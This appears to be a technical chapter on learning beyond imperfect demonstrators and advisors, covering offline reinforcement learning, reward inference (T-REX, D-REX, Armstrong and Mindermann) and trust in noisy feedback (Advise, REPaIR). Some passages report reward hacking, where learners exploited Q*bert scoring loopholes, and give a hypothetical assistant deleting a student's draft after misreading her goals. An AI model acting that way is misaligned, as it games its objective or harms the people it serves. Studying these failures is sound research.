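All rules that compare estimated values share a statistical problem. Suppose the demonstrated action is worth 0.60 and each of ten alternatives is worth 0.50. The critic estimates the demonstrated action's value accurately because that action appears many times in the recordings, but its estimates for the alternatives have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1.

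The highest of ten such estimates averages about 0.65. It exceeds 0.60 in 82% of cases, so the learner usually overrides a better action, losing 0.10 each time. If the estimate for the demonstrated action is equally noisy, the learner still overrides it 68% of the time. With 100 alternatives, the highest estimate averages about 0.75. The critic's estimates are right on average for each action, but the learner picks the action whose value the critic overestimates most.

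The error also spreads to earlier decisions. If the training target uses the highest estimate in the next state, the 0.65 becomes the target for the previous decision. If every action at every step is really worth 0.50, and each step has ten actions with fresh errors of the same size, the highest estimate grows by about 0.15 per step. Four steps back, it exceeds 1, which is more than any run in the junction task can earn.

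*Double Q-learning*, which DQfD uses, reduces this bias by choosing the action with one set of estimates and evaluating it with another. If the errors in the two sets are independent, the chosen alternative is valued at 0.50 on average instead of 0.65. This stops the inflated value from spreading, but the learner can still choose the wrong action.

A bound on the errors gives a bound on the damage. Let Q be the true value of each action if the demonstrator finishes the run, and suppose every estimate Q̂ is within δ of it. The learner picks an action a because its estimate is at least as high as that of the demonstrated action a_E. Then

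Q(a) ≥ Q̂(a) − δ ≥ Q̂(a_E) − δ ≥ Q(a_E) − 2δ.

If each value estimate is off by at most δ, overriding a demonstrated action can lose up to 2δ in value. This worst case happens when the estimate for the alternative is δ too high and the one for the demonstrated action is δ too low. By the performance difference lemma, these losses add up to at most 2δH over a run of H decisions. With 20 decisions, errors of 0.01 could add up to a loss of 0.40.

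The same inequalities suggest a safer rule, which is to override only when the alternative's estimate leads by more than 2δ, because the alternative is then certain to be better. In the example with ten alternatives, requiring a lead of 0.2 reduces wrong overrides from 82% of cases to about 1%. However, the learner may miss any improvement smaller than 4δ. At the red sign, the gap between the exits is 1, so the rule still corrects B's mistake as long as δ is below 0.25.

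### Keeping bad estimates from doing damage

In practice, a trainer rarely knows δ, and it differs between actions. *Pessimistic* methods subtract a penalty from each action's estimated value, and the penalty is larger for actions with less data. If each run ends in success or failure, the average of n outcomes has a standard deviation of about 0.5/√n, and a cautious penalty is twice that, or 1/√n. An alternative estimated at 0.65 after 25 trials then scores 0.45, while a demonstrated action estimated at 0.60 after 400 trials scores 0.55, so the learner keeps the demonstrated action.

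Another remedy is to train several critics and override only when all of them prefer the alternative. If the demonstrated action's value is known and the critics' errors are independent, requiring two critics to agree reduces wrong overrides in the example from 82% to 22%, and requiring five makes them very rare. But critics trained on the same recordings don't have independent errors, and they may all be wrong about an action that nobody has tried.

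The learner can also stay close to the data, either by penalizing departures from the recorded policy, as in advantage weighting, or by considering only actions that appear often enough in the recordings. Like pessimism, both restrictions guard against imaginary improvements but also rule out some real ones. If applied strictly, none of the three lets the learner pick an exit that the recordings never show.

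The most direct check is to run the new policy and count its successes. *Physical AI* recommends independent tests on the robot between rounds of training and warns that a policy can exploit errors in a learned simulator to get inflated estimates. Testing can be slow, though, because it takes about 400 runs of each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 50% and 60%. Testing the whole policy also doesn't identify which overrides helped.

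### When value-based learning beats cloning

*Offline reinforcement learning* uses recorded rewards but never runs the learner's policy during training. Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, compared it with cloning because earlier studies had reached mixed conclusions. For tasks whose total reward is at most 1, their bounds on the shortfall from the best policy are, apart from constants and logarithmic factors:

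- cloning: (C − 1)·H/2 + S·H/N
- pessimistic offline learning: √(C·S·H/N) + C·S·H/N.

S is the number of states and N is the number of recorded decisions. C measures how badly the recordings cover the best policy's decisions. It is the largest ratio of a decision's share of the best policy's runs to its share of the recordings, so C = 1 when the recordings come from the best policy itself.

In that case, cloning has the better bound, and Kumar and colleagues prove that no method can do much better on every task. For mentor A, C is about 1.8, because A's recordings rarely reach the last junctions. With more recordings, pessimistic learning's bound still shrinks to zero, but the first term of cloning's bound does not. For mentor B, whose recordings never show the right exit at the red sign, C is infinite and neither method has a guarantee.

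Value-based learning can also outperform cloning when the demonstrations are good, if most decisions leave room for error, unlike those in the junction task. For example, a robot can approach an object in many ways and needs precision only when grasping it. Cloning has to learn the demonstrator's exact choice everywhere, while a learner that sees rewards can take any good action outside the few critical moments.

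Kumar and colleagues tested these ideas with CQL, a pessimistic method, on simulated robot tasks. The last column shows results for CQL trained on the same number of recordings from a deliberately noisy version of the scripted expert, including failed attempts.

| Task | Cloning, expert data | CQL untuned, expert data | CQL tuned, expert data | CQL, noisy data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, then grasp | 33% | 23% | 52% | 92% |
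| Close, open, then grasp | 17% | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Pick, place, open, then grasp | 15% | 12% | 24% | 86% |

The noisy recordings helped because they showed the consequences of mistakes and how to recover from them. Tuning also mattered, since without it CQL was often no better than cloning, and on one simulated maze it succeeded 21% of the time, compared with 53% for cloning. Kumar and colleagues tuned CQL without extra test runs but reported cloning's best result during training, so the comparison favoured cloning.

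The results were less impressive with human demonstrations. On four tasks with a simulated hand, tuned CQL scored seven points higher than cloning on one, seven points lower on another, and about the same on the other two. Those differences are within the uncertainty of three training runs. These methods can evidently use a script's deliberate random errors more easily than whatever distinguishes one person's demonstrations from the best policy.

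### Robots that learn from their own attempts

Recent work relies more on experience collected after the demonstrations. In *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning*, Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) give the learner only the sequence of states that an expert passed through, not the actions. The learner infers the actions from its own exploration and uses a confidence measure to shift between the expert's guidance and its own estimates. It earned up to 130% more reward than a standard algorithm, but that algorithm had no expert data.

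The robotics company Physical Intelligence has applied the idea to real robots. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, describe a method called RECAP for improving a large model that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. After training on demonstrations, it repeats these steps:

1. Run the robot on the task and have people record whether each attempt succeeded. In some attempts, an operator takes over to correct mistakes.
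2. Train a value function on all the data so far to predict how many steps remain until success, with a large penalty for failure.
3. Label each recorded action "positive" if its advantage is above a threshold for that task, and "negative" otherwise.
4. Retrain the policy on everything, with the label as an extra input, and then request "positive" actions when the robot works.

The value function predicts the average outcome of the recorded behaviour, so its training target never uses the highest estimate over untried actions. This avoids one source of overestimation, but Amin and colleagues acknowledge that the value function can't find the best policy as directly as other critics can.

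In making espresso and folding varied laundry, RECAP more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate compared with the same model trained on demonstrations alone. On T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of 300 attempts without human corrections raised successes per hour by 50%. In another test, a robot often left a shirt's collar facing down, and two rounds of 600 attempts without corrections raised its success rate to 97%. Advantage-weighted cloning on the same data as RECAP's final model produced a slower robot, probably because it gives little weight to much of the data. These comparisons are between trained policies, so they show that RECAP improved on what cloning learned from the operators but don't show whether it outperformed the operators.

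Amin and colleagues use corrections mainly to fix large mistakes, because an operator who takes over can't guarantee consistent quality or improve subtle things such as speed. Yet RECAP labels every correction "positive", whatever the value function predicts. They call this reasonable if experts always correct well, and found that it helped. If mentor B were the operator, every takeover at the red sign would add a wrong turn to the training data with a "positive" label, even though the run failed.

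## Working out what the demonstrator was trying to do

Mentor B takes the wrong exit at the red sign but is still trying to finish the drive. A learner that knew this could pursue B's goal and ignore B's turn. Overriding a demonstrator with value estimates requires someone to supply rewards, and for many tasks nobody can write them down. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, the learner looks for a reward function that would explain the demonstrator's choices, then searches for the policy that earns the most of that reward. If the demonstrator pursued the goal badly, the learner may do better.

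But a learner that takes every choice at face value will explain the mistakes too, and conclude that B likes the side road.

### Noisily rational demonstrators

The usual way to allow for mistakes is to assume that the demonstrator is *noisily rational*, meaning that better actions are more likely but never certain. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, call this the most popular random model in reward inference. The probability of an action rises exponentially with its value:

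π(a | s) = exp(β · Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β · Q(s, a′)),

where the sum runs over all the available actions a′. The *rationality constant* β sets how reliable the demonstrator is. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the demonstrator almost always picks the best action. With two exits, the better one is chosen this often:

| Values of the two exits | β = 1 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 73% | 95% |
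| 1 and 0.8 | 55% | 65% |

Minor mistakes are therefore more common than serious ones, unlike under uniform noise. The model fits Mentor A with β just under 3, if we calculate the value of an exit assuming perfect driving afterwards.

The learner infers a goal by inverting the formula. If a driver takes one of two exits on 95 of 100 visits, the inferred gap in value between them is about 2.9/β. That is 0.98 if β is 3 and 2.9 if β is 1, so the learner can't tell from these choices alone whether the driver is careful with a weak preference or careless with a strong one.

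β also sets how much each choice counts as evidence. Suppose the learner is deciding between two explanations, that the driver wants to stay on the road or that the driver wants the side road. Each choice of an exit multiplies the odds by e^β, which is 2.7 at β = 1 and 20 at β = 3. Mentor A's occasional slips soon cancel out. But after ten visits to the red sign, a learner with β = 3 will be about ten trillion to one sure that mentor B wants the side road. The model treats every mistake as a random error, and so it turns a systematic one into a preference.

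### Learning a reward from ranked runs

One remedy is to explain why some runs are better than others, instead of explaining why the demonstrator acted as they did. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, introduced a method of this kind called T-REX. Someone ranks the recorded runs from worst to best, and a neural network learns a reward for each state so that better runs collect more in total. If runs i and j collect totals Rᵢ and Rⱼ, the network's probability that j is the better run is

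exp(Rⱼ) / (exp(Rᵢ) + exp(Rⱼ)).

This applies the same noisily rational formula to the person doing the ranking. Training raises the probability of the rankings that person gave, and a standard reinforcement learning program then maximises the learned reward.

Mentor B's recordings, ranked by how far each run got, would be enough for T-REX. The ranking captures where runs stop, which cloning did not use. The side road at junction 7 appears only in the worst runs and junctions 8 to 20 only in the best, so the later junctions earn a high reward. A learner practising in a simulator would try the other exit at the red sign, reach junction 8 and keep going.

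In their Atari tests, Brown and colleagues took 12 runs of each game from a program saved at successive stages of its training, and ranked them by their true scores. They hid the on-screen score from the reward network. The network compared short clips, mostly 50 to 100 observations long, and the clip from the better run always started at the same point as the other or later. This encouraged a reward that rises as the game progresses.

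Ranking takes effort, and sometimes only unranked runs exist. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, therefore produce the ranking automatically. Their method, D-REX, works as follows:

1. Clone the demonstrator.
2. Run the clone with several levels of added noise. At noise level ε, it takes a random action with probability ε.
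3. Rank the runs by noise level, with the noisiest last.
4. Train a T-REX reward on this ranking and maximise it.

The method assumes that the clone is better than random and that more noise makes it worse. A clone of mentor A, which finishes 36% of its runs, would finish 30% with 2% noise, 3% with 25% noise and 0.2% with 50% noise, so the ranking would be right.

With a clone of mentor B, the ranking is right overall because random exits ruin more runs than they rescue. But the noise also makes the clone take the side road at the red sign less often. The side road is therefore more common in the runs ranked as better, so D-REX tends to reward it. Whether the learner still goes the right way depends on how much reward D-REX gives the later junctions.

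The two methods had different demonstrations, so the table compares each only with its own best one.

| Game | Best demonstration for T-REX | T-REX | Best demonstration for D-REX | D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 2,216 | 7,220 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 59 | 95 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 134 | 248 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | – | – |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 14 | −9.5 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 850 | 22,544 |
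| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 720 | 801 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 930 | 1,123 |

These results were striking in 2019, when imitation methods usually scored below their demonstrators. But both papers report the best of three training runs, which exaggerates the smaller gains, and the demonstrators in the table were partly trained programs. When T-REX learned from correctly ranked demonstrations by novice human players, it beat the players' best run in three of five games.

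T-REX also tolerated some ranking errors. Paid workers who watched pairs of videos ranked 63% to 88% of the pairs correctly, depending on the game, and the learner still beat the demonstrator in five of eight games.

Pan and colleagues object that both methods maximise a fixed learned reward, which can mislead a learner once it reaches states missing from the demonstrations. They were promoting a rival method, but the original results support their objection. T-REX never scored a point in Hero, and in Pong its reward came to favour long games that neither side clearly won.

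The high scores of T-REX and D-REX on Q*bert are not good evidence that either learner had worked out what the demonstrator was trying to do. T-REX's learned reward matched the true score poorly, but the learner found a repeatable way to score by luring an enemy off the edge of the board. D-REX exploited a known loophole worth almost unlimited points.

Brown and colleagues also prove a condition under which a learner is certain to beat its demonstrator:

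J(best policy) − J(demonstrator) > d + 2e/(1 − γ).

Here d measures how differently the learner and the best policy distribute their time over states, e is the largest error in the learned reward at any state, and γ is the discount per step. A worse demonstrator is easier to beat. If γ is 0.99 and e is 0.01, the demonstrator must fall short by more than 2, on a scale where a run that earns 1 at every step totals 100. But a trainer can't check the condition from the recordings, because e covers every state, including those that appear in no recording.

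### Why behaviour alone can't reveal the goal

Rankings add information that the demonstrator's actions don't contain. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that some addition of this kind is unavoidable. Their argument goes like this:

1. Describe a person as a pair. The *reward function* is what the person wants. The *planner* turns any reward function into a policy, and contains all the person's skill, biases and false beliefs.
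2. Suppose the learner already knows the person's policy perfectly, so that more recordings would add nothing.
3. For every possible reward function, there is a planner that produces this policy. The simplest example is a planner that ignores the reward and always behaves this way. Behaviour therefore rules out no goal at all.
4. Perhaps the learner should prefer the simplest pair, where simplicity means the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Running a planner on its reward function gives the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
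5. Some absurd pairs are almost that simple. One is a person who wants nothing and behaves this way regardless. Another is a perfectly rational person whose only wish, at each moment, is to do exactly what they do.
6. A sensible pair has to specify how strong each bias is and when it operates. Those details don't follow from the policy, so the sensible pair is longer, and a preference for simplicity favours the absurd ones.
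7. Reversing both the reward and the planner gives a person who wants the opposite and always fails to get it. This pair produces the same policy and is about as simple as the original.

Mentor B, for example, may want to finish but misunderstand the red sign, may want to make exactly the turns B makes, or may want to fail but be very bad at failing. All three descriptions predict every turn B will make. Sriraman and colleagues' two mentors, who differ only in whether their wrong choices are deliberate, are a mild case of the same problem.

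A learner that doesn't know which goal is right can't avoid the risk of a large loss by being cautious. Suppose its policy finishes a share x of its runs. Compared with the best policy, it loses 1 − x if the demonstrator wanted to finish and x if the demonstrator wanted to fail. At least one of these losses is always a half or more. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general version of this result, in which every policy risks at least half of the worst possible loss.

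Step 6 is the weakest. Armstrong and Mindermann state it as a conjecture and support it with examples, such as an irrelevant number that shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Simplicity also depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the sensible description is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that the absurd pairs are short in any reasonable language. Steps 3 and 7 don't depend on the conjecture, and they are enough to rule out a learner that relies on behaviour and simplicity alone.

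### Adding assumptions, and the cost of wrong ones

People infer each other's goals all the time and often agree on them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others want and what counts as rational, and that a learner needs such assumptions too. Their objection therefore rules out inference without assumptions, and the practical problem is to find assumptions that are true.

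Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn from data how a demonstrator plans. They assumed that a demonstrator plans in the same way across similar tasks. That assumption isn't enough, because it also fits a person who always wants the opposite and always fails to get it. So they added one of two assumptions, either that the learner knows the demonstrator's goal in some tasks or that the demonstrator is close to optimal.

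If the learner knew the goals of some of mentor B's drives, it could identify B's mistakes. If a trainer asks B to drive to a stated destination and B takes the wrong exit at the red sign, the turn must be a mistake. The learner can then discount B's turns at red signs on drives whose destination it doesn't know.

In the experiments, six simulated demonstrators moved around small grids in which seven squares carried rewards. One demonstrator was optimal and the other five had biases, such as looking only a few steps ahead or misjudging the chance of slipping. Each also had a noisy version. The learner inferred the rewards and planned with them, and Shah and colleagues measured how much of the available reward the plan earned. The table shows the average result for each group of six demonstrators.

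| What the learner assumes | Demonstrators without noise | Noisy demonstrators |
|---|---|---|
| The demonstrator is optimal | 87% | 47% |
| The demonstrator is noisily rational | 75% | 85% |
| Goals are known in some tasks; it learns the planner | 87% | 92% |
| The demonstrator is close to optimal; it learns the planner | 87% | 86% |
| The demonstrator is close to optimal; it plans exactly | 96% | 48% |

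The first four rows use a neural network as the planner, and the last uses a planning formula. Shah and colleagues concluded that the network's inaccuracy hurts performance more than learning the demonstrator's bias helps. Their conclusion holds for demonstrators without noise, where the formula leads by nine points. The formula does far worse with noisy demonstrators, so its precision helps only where its assumptions roughly hold.

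Wrong assumptions about the demonstrator sometimes badly distorted the inferred rewards. A learner that assumed a noisily rational demonstrator was optimal earned only 8.5% of the available reward. When Shah and colleagues dropped the assumption that the demonstrator was close to optimal, and the learner had no known goals to work from, it earned between −4% and 3%, much as the objection implies. Bias mattered less than noise, possibly because even a biased demonstrator usually ended up at the best square, so the learner could tell which square that was.

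Shah and colleagues also describe a student who allows two weeks to write a paper and misses the deadline. A learner that assumes the student overvalues immediate pleasure might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing. An assistant acting on this might delete the draft so the student could enjoy writing it again.

When the learner's model of a bias is right, the bias can make the goal easier to infer. A perfectly rational driver always takes the better exit, whether it is worth 0.2 or 1 more than the other. A noisily rational driver with β = 3 takes it 65% of the time in the first case and 95% in the second, so how often the driver errs indicates how much more the better exit is worth to them. Chan and colleagues tested this with simulated people in small random environments, where the learner had to identify the true reward among 64 candidates. Seven of the eight kinds of irrationality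 they tried allowed better inference than perfect rationality, at some strength of the bias and with enough data.

The learner in those tests knew the kind of bias and its strength. When Chan and colleagues instead had it treat systematically biased people as noisily rational, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its initial beliefs. A learner that knew the kind of bias but not its exact strength still did better than one that assumed noisy rationality.

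Both studies used simulated demonstrators because nobody can look up a real person's reward function to check the inferred one. They show how much a correct model of the demonstrator helps, but a trainer still has to find one for real people.

### Demonstrators who are teaching

A demonstrator may also depart from the best action on purpose, to make the goal clearer. Ho, Littman and colleagues, in *Showing versus Doing*, model such a teacher as someone who imagines an observer. The observer assumes the teacher is simply doing the task and updates its beliefs about the goal. The teacher then favours demonstrations that would lead the observer to the right goal:

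P(demonstration | goal) ∝ P(observer infers goal | demonstration)^α,

where a larger α means a more deliberate teacher.

In the first experiment, 59 people moved around a grid with three possible goal squares. Some were told only to reach the goal, and others to show a partner where it was. Those showing a partner more often chose the route that ruled out the other goals early, on an average of 1.8 of 3 trials, compared with 1.1 for the other group.

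In the second experiment, coloured tiles could be safe or dangerous. People who were just doing the task took short routes, while people who were showing it wandered across safe coloured tiles and sometimes looped. An ordinary inverse reinforcement learning program learned the tiles' values better from the routes meant to show the task, although it didn't model them as teaching.

Cloning mistakes the loops for part of the task and copies them. A learner that expects to be taught can make the opposite mistake. If the shortest route happens to miss the purple tile, it may conclude that purple is dangerous when the demonstrator was only in a hurry. Since the instructions changed how people behaved, a trainer should record what each demonstrator was told.

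### Learning what counts as correct

A learner doesn't always need to identify a single goal. A mathematics question may have millions of correct written solutions, and the learner has to produce only one. In *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) give the learner a list of candidate *standards*, each specifying which answers to each question are correct. They assume the true standard is on the list, but they make no assumptions about how the demonstrator chooses among correct answers.

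Fitting the demonstrator's answers as closely as possible can lead a learner to the wrong standard. Suppose there is one question with 20 possible answers, and the demonstrator always gives answer 1. The true standard accepts answers 1 to 11, and a false one accepts answer 1 and answers 12 to 20. If the learner models the demonstrator as picking at random among the correct answers, answer 1 has probability 1/11 under the true standard and 1/10 under the false one, so the false one fits better. A learner that then picks at random among the answers the false standard accepts is right 10% of the time, however many demonstrations it sees. It would always be right if it gave answer 1, which both standards accept.

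Joshi and colleagues' rule is to give every standard a weight of 1 and repeat these steps for each question:

1. Give the answer that has the highest total weight among the standards that accept it.
2. Look at the demonstrator's answer, and discard every standard that rejects it.
3. Double the weight of each remaining standard that rejects the learner's own answer.

If the demonstrator is always correct, the learner makes at most log₂ N mistakes with N candidate standards, even though it never finds out whether its answers were right. For a thousand standards, that is at most nine mistakes.

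The learner's answer had the most weight behind it, so the standards that reject it but accept the demonstrator's answer can't outweigh the standards that accept it but reject the demonstrator's. Step 3 therefore adds no more weight than step 2 removes, and the total never exceeds N. The true standard is never discarded, and its weight doubles each time the learner makes a mistake. After M mistakes its weight is 2^M, so 2^M can't exceed N. A simple majority vote among the surviving standards lacks this doubling and can make a number of mistakes proportional to N.

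The strict version is fragile, since a single wrong answer from the demonstrator permanently eliminates the true standard. A gentler version for imperfect demonstrators only reduces the weight of standards that reject the demonstrator's answer. It guarantees that the learner does nearly as well as the demonstrator, but it needs more demonstrations when the demonstrator is further from optimal. Mentor B would still mislead the learner, because every visit to the red sign reduces the weight of the standard that accepts only the right exit, but not of a standard that accepts B's exit.

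## Estimating how far to trust an advisor's comments and suggestions

An advisor who says "right" or "wrong" after each turn, or suggests the next one, can guide a learner long before it first finishes a run and earns a reward. In the junction task the reward is always correct but rare at first, while the advisor's comments are frequent but sometimes wrong, so the learner needs a rule for how much weight to give each.

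### The Advise algorithm

Early methods usually turned a comment into extra reward, such as +1 for "right". Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues objected in *Policy Shaping* (2013) that it is unclear how large a reward "right" should be, and instead treated it as a statement about which action is best. Their algorithm, Advise, describes the advisor with one number, the *consistency* C, which is the probability that a comment is correct.

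Suppose the advisor has said "right" n times and "wrong" m times about one action in one state. If the action is the best one, a record like this has probability proportional to Cⁿ(1 − C)ᵐ. If it isn't, the probability is proportional to (1 − C)ⁿCᵐ. With even odds beforehand, and Δ = n − m,

P(action is best) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ).

Each net approval multiplies the odds by C/(1 − C), which is 4 at C = 0.8 and 1.22 at C = 0.55.

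| Net approvals (Δ) | C = 0.55 | C = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 80% |
| 2 | 60% | 94% |
| 5 | 73% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 88% | 99.9999% |

Only the difference between the number of approvals and disapprovals counts, so 11 approvals and 9 disapprovals give the same 94% as 2 approvals and no disapprovals. But an advisor who is right 80% of the time would split 20 comments that evenly only about one time in a hundred, so such a record suggests that C is too high for that state.

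Advise then multiplies the probabilities from the comments, π_F, by those from the learner's own experience, π_R:

π(a | s) ∝ π_R(a | s) · π_F(a | s).

If the learner's experience favours the left exit by 9 to 1 and two approvals at C = 0.8 favour the right exit by 16 to 1, it goes right 64% of the time. The comments influence which actions the learner tries, but its value estimates come only from rewards.

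Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on small versions of the video games Pac-Man and Frogger, with a simulated advisor that made random errors. They scored learning over 300 games on a scale where 0 means no better than learning without comments and 1 is the best possible. With a correct comment after every action, Advise scored 0.77 on Pac-Man and 0.45 on Frogger. When only 55% of the comments were correct, it scored 0.21 and 0.16. When the comments were all correct but followed only a tenth of the actions, they gave almost no benefit, with scores of −0.01 and 0.02.

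*Improving interactive reinforcement learning* (2019) found instead that the consistency of advice mattered much more than its frequency, and that more advice slightly lowered the reward when consistency was poor. The results probably differ because the learners used advice differently. Advise adds up comments, so random errors cancel, while a learner that just follows each suggestion gains nothing from earlier ones.

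Advise had the advantage of being given the true C in these tests. Griffith and colleagues also tested it with wrong estimates when the true C was 0.8. An estimate of 0.55 removed nearly all the benefit, while an estimate of 1.0 made learning faster. They recommend using the closest overestimate, which is reasonable when errors are random and comments are plentiful.

### Ten approvals of the same wrong turn

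Mentor B, as an advisor, approves the wrong exit every time the red sign appears. After ten approvals, Advise with C = 0.8 calculates odds of about a million to one in favour of that exit.

The learner's own experience may not be enough to overcome this. Suppose it has learned the true values, 1 for the right exit and 0 for the wrong one, and chooses in proportion to exp(Q/τ), where the *temperature* τ controls how much it experiments. With τ = 0.1, the learned values favour the right exit by e¹⁰, or about 22,000 to 1. The comments favour the wrong exit by a million to one, so when the two are combined, the learner takes the wrong exit 98% of the time. More comments make this worse, because their odds keep growing while the odds from the learned values stay fixed.

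The formula wrongly treats ten approvals of an action as ten independent judgements. Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, who tested Advise with people in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (2015), note that someone who misjudges an action once may be more likely to misjudge it again.

Changing the model so that the advisor has a settled opinion about each action limits the damage. This opinion is wrong with probability q, and the advisor sometimes misreports it by accident. Repeated comments reveal the opinion but not whether it is correct, so the odds never exceed (1 − q)/q. If q is 5%, the limit is 19 to 1, and the learner with τ = 0.1 takes the right exit more than 99.9% of the time. The repeat test measures only accidental errors, so a trainer would have to estimate q from states where the best action is already known.

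### Learning C instead of assuming it

Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills*, estimate C by comparing the comments with what the learner has found out for itself:

1. Start with C = 0.5, which gives the comments no influence.
2. Combine the learner's own policy with the comments to get P, the probability that an action is best.
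3. Set C to the expected share of correct comments, which is P times the share of "right" comments plus 1 − P times the share of "wrong" ones.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until C settles, and average the results over the states the learner visits.

The estimate is unreliable when it comes from a single state. Suppose an advisor approves an exit ten times and the learner's own policy gives that exit a 60% probability. C rises to 0.6, then to 0.99, and ends near 1. If the learner's policy gives the exit a 40% probability, C falls to nearly 0. A slight preference, perhaps based on one lucky run, therefore determines whether the advisor is rated as perfect or always wrong. Yamagata and colleagues reduce this problem by giving more weight to states with many comments and large value estimates.

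In Pac-Man tests with a single simulated advisor, one who was right 20% of the time helped about as much as one who was right 80% of the time, because the learner could reverse the comments. Fixing C, the assumed probability that the advisor is right, at 0.8 instead severely hurt learning when that value was wrong.

Using a single C for all states makes mentor B more dangerous. If B comments on every turn of a learner that finishes its runs, about 97% of the comments are correct, because B is wrong only at the red sign. With C at 0.97, each approval of the wrong exit there multiplies the odds in its favor by about 30, and ten approvals produce odds of hundreds of trillions to one. Yamagata and colleagues suggest, as future work, estimating C separately for groups of states.

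In *Explore, Exploit or Listen* (Lin, Harrison and colleagues, 2017), the learner tracks confidence in the comments and uses it to decide when to listen, when to follow its learned policy and when to explore. Tests in Minecraft with a simulated advisor suggested that this method tolerates very inaccurate comments. An earlier method by Sridharan trains an ensemble of policies from rewards and weights the advisor by how often these policies agree with one learned from the comments. All these checks depend on the learner's value estimates, which can be least reliable for actions it has rarely tried.

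### Trust that depends on the situation

REPaIR, a filter introduced by Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz, in *Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback* (2020), estimates trust separately for each action in each state:

1. Record the highest total reward of any run that included the action.
2. Rescale this figure so that the lowest on record is 0 and the highest is 1. The result is the trust in an approval, and 1 minus the result is the trust in a disapproval.
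3. Keep the comment if its trust is above an upper threshold, reverse it if its trust is below a lower one, and otherwise discard it.

No run that took the exit B approves at the red sign earned a reward, so REPaIR reverses those approvals once any run has finished. It also reverses B's disapprovals of the correct exit, but only after a run has taken that exit and finished, so until then both exits look equally bad.

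The filter needs a correct reward, and it is vulnerable to luck because it uses the best run. If an action usually fails but succeeded once, REPaIR will keep treating approvals of it as reliable.

In the deterministic simulated test, the learner had to put four objects in one bin and two in another. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues made the errors systematic by giving correct comments in randomly chosen states and wrong ones in all the others. They ran Advise with the filter at C = 0.8 and compared it with Advise without the filter at ten values of C from 0.01 to 0.99.

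| States with correct comments | Values of C that the filtered version beat | Values of C that beat the filtered version |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 4 |
| 20% | 6 | 0 |
| 40% | 10 | 0 |
| 60% | 5 | 3 |
| 80% | 5 | 2 |
| 100% | 6 | 3 |

The filter helps a trainer who doesn't know C, but some of the values it beat were poor guesses, such as distrusting an advisor who was always right. The filter beat learning from rewards alone only when at least 60% of states received correct comments. In a test with a real robot arm, whose camera sometimes lost sight of the cup the arm was meant to grasp, the filter's advantage over five runs could have been due to chance.

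Scherf, Turan and Koert (2022), in *Learning from Unreliable Human Action Advice in Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, apply a similar outcome check to suggested actions. They also check whether the advisor's last ten suggestions in a state agree, and look for signs of doubt in the advisor's response time and face. They set trust to the lowest of the three results.

In their grid-world test, a simulated advisor was wrong in one state. When the wrong suggestions varied, an agent that checked consistency and outcomes learned faster than one that reduced its trust on a fixed schedule. When the advisor always made the same wrong suggestion, the checks were no better than the schedule, and both agents learned more slowly than one without advice. Adding a simulated sign of doubt, which accompanied 95% of the wrong suggestions, solved the problem.

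People with a false belief may show no such doubt. Scherf and colleagues asked 28 people to help a robot sort objects by weight, but coloured labels on the boxes misled them into thinking colour mattered. When nobody told them the results, they suggested a box in a median of 1.60 seconds, faster than the 1.81 seconds they took for other steps, although their box suggestions were more often wrong. In another task, people knew that weight mattered but did not know the limits. They took 2.56 seconds to place unfamiliar objects and 1.17 seconds to place familiar ones. Response time can therefore reveal doubt, but it would not expose mentor B's errors, because mentor B has no doubt. The same problem applies to *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance* (2025), in which advisors state how uncertain they are.

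### Comments in states that never recur

Counting approvals works only if the learner returns to the same state. A robot arm may never be in exactly the same position twice, so Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz (2021), in *Extending Policy Shaping to Continuous State Spaces*, train a neural network to predict y, the probability that an action is best, from comments on similar states. Their method, Deep Policy Shaping, minimises

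−log [yC + (1 − y)(1 − C)] after a "right", and

−log [y(1 − C) + (1 − y)C] after a "wrong".

This is the forward correction for noisy labels, with both flip rates equal to 1 − C. If y is 0.9 and the advisor says "wrong", the loss is 1.35 at C = 0.8 and 2.30 at C = 1, so the network changes less in response to an unreliable advisor. Several output branches share one base network and act as an ensemble, which helps show where predictions are uncertain.

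The researchers tested the method on a simulated arm with a pretrained program as the advisor. They compared it with DQN-TAMER, which also learns to predict comments but doesn't model their error rate. The table shows the difference between each method's total reward during training and the total reward from learning without comments, averaged over 100 random settings.

| Correct comments | Deep Policy Shaping | DQN-TAMER |
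|---|---|---|
| 100% | +16% | +5% |
| 75% | +4% | +1% |
| 60% | −2% | −6% |

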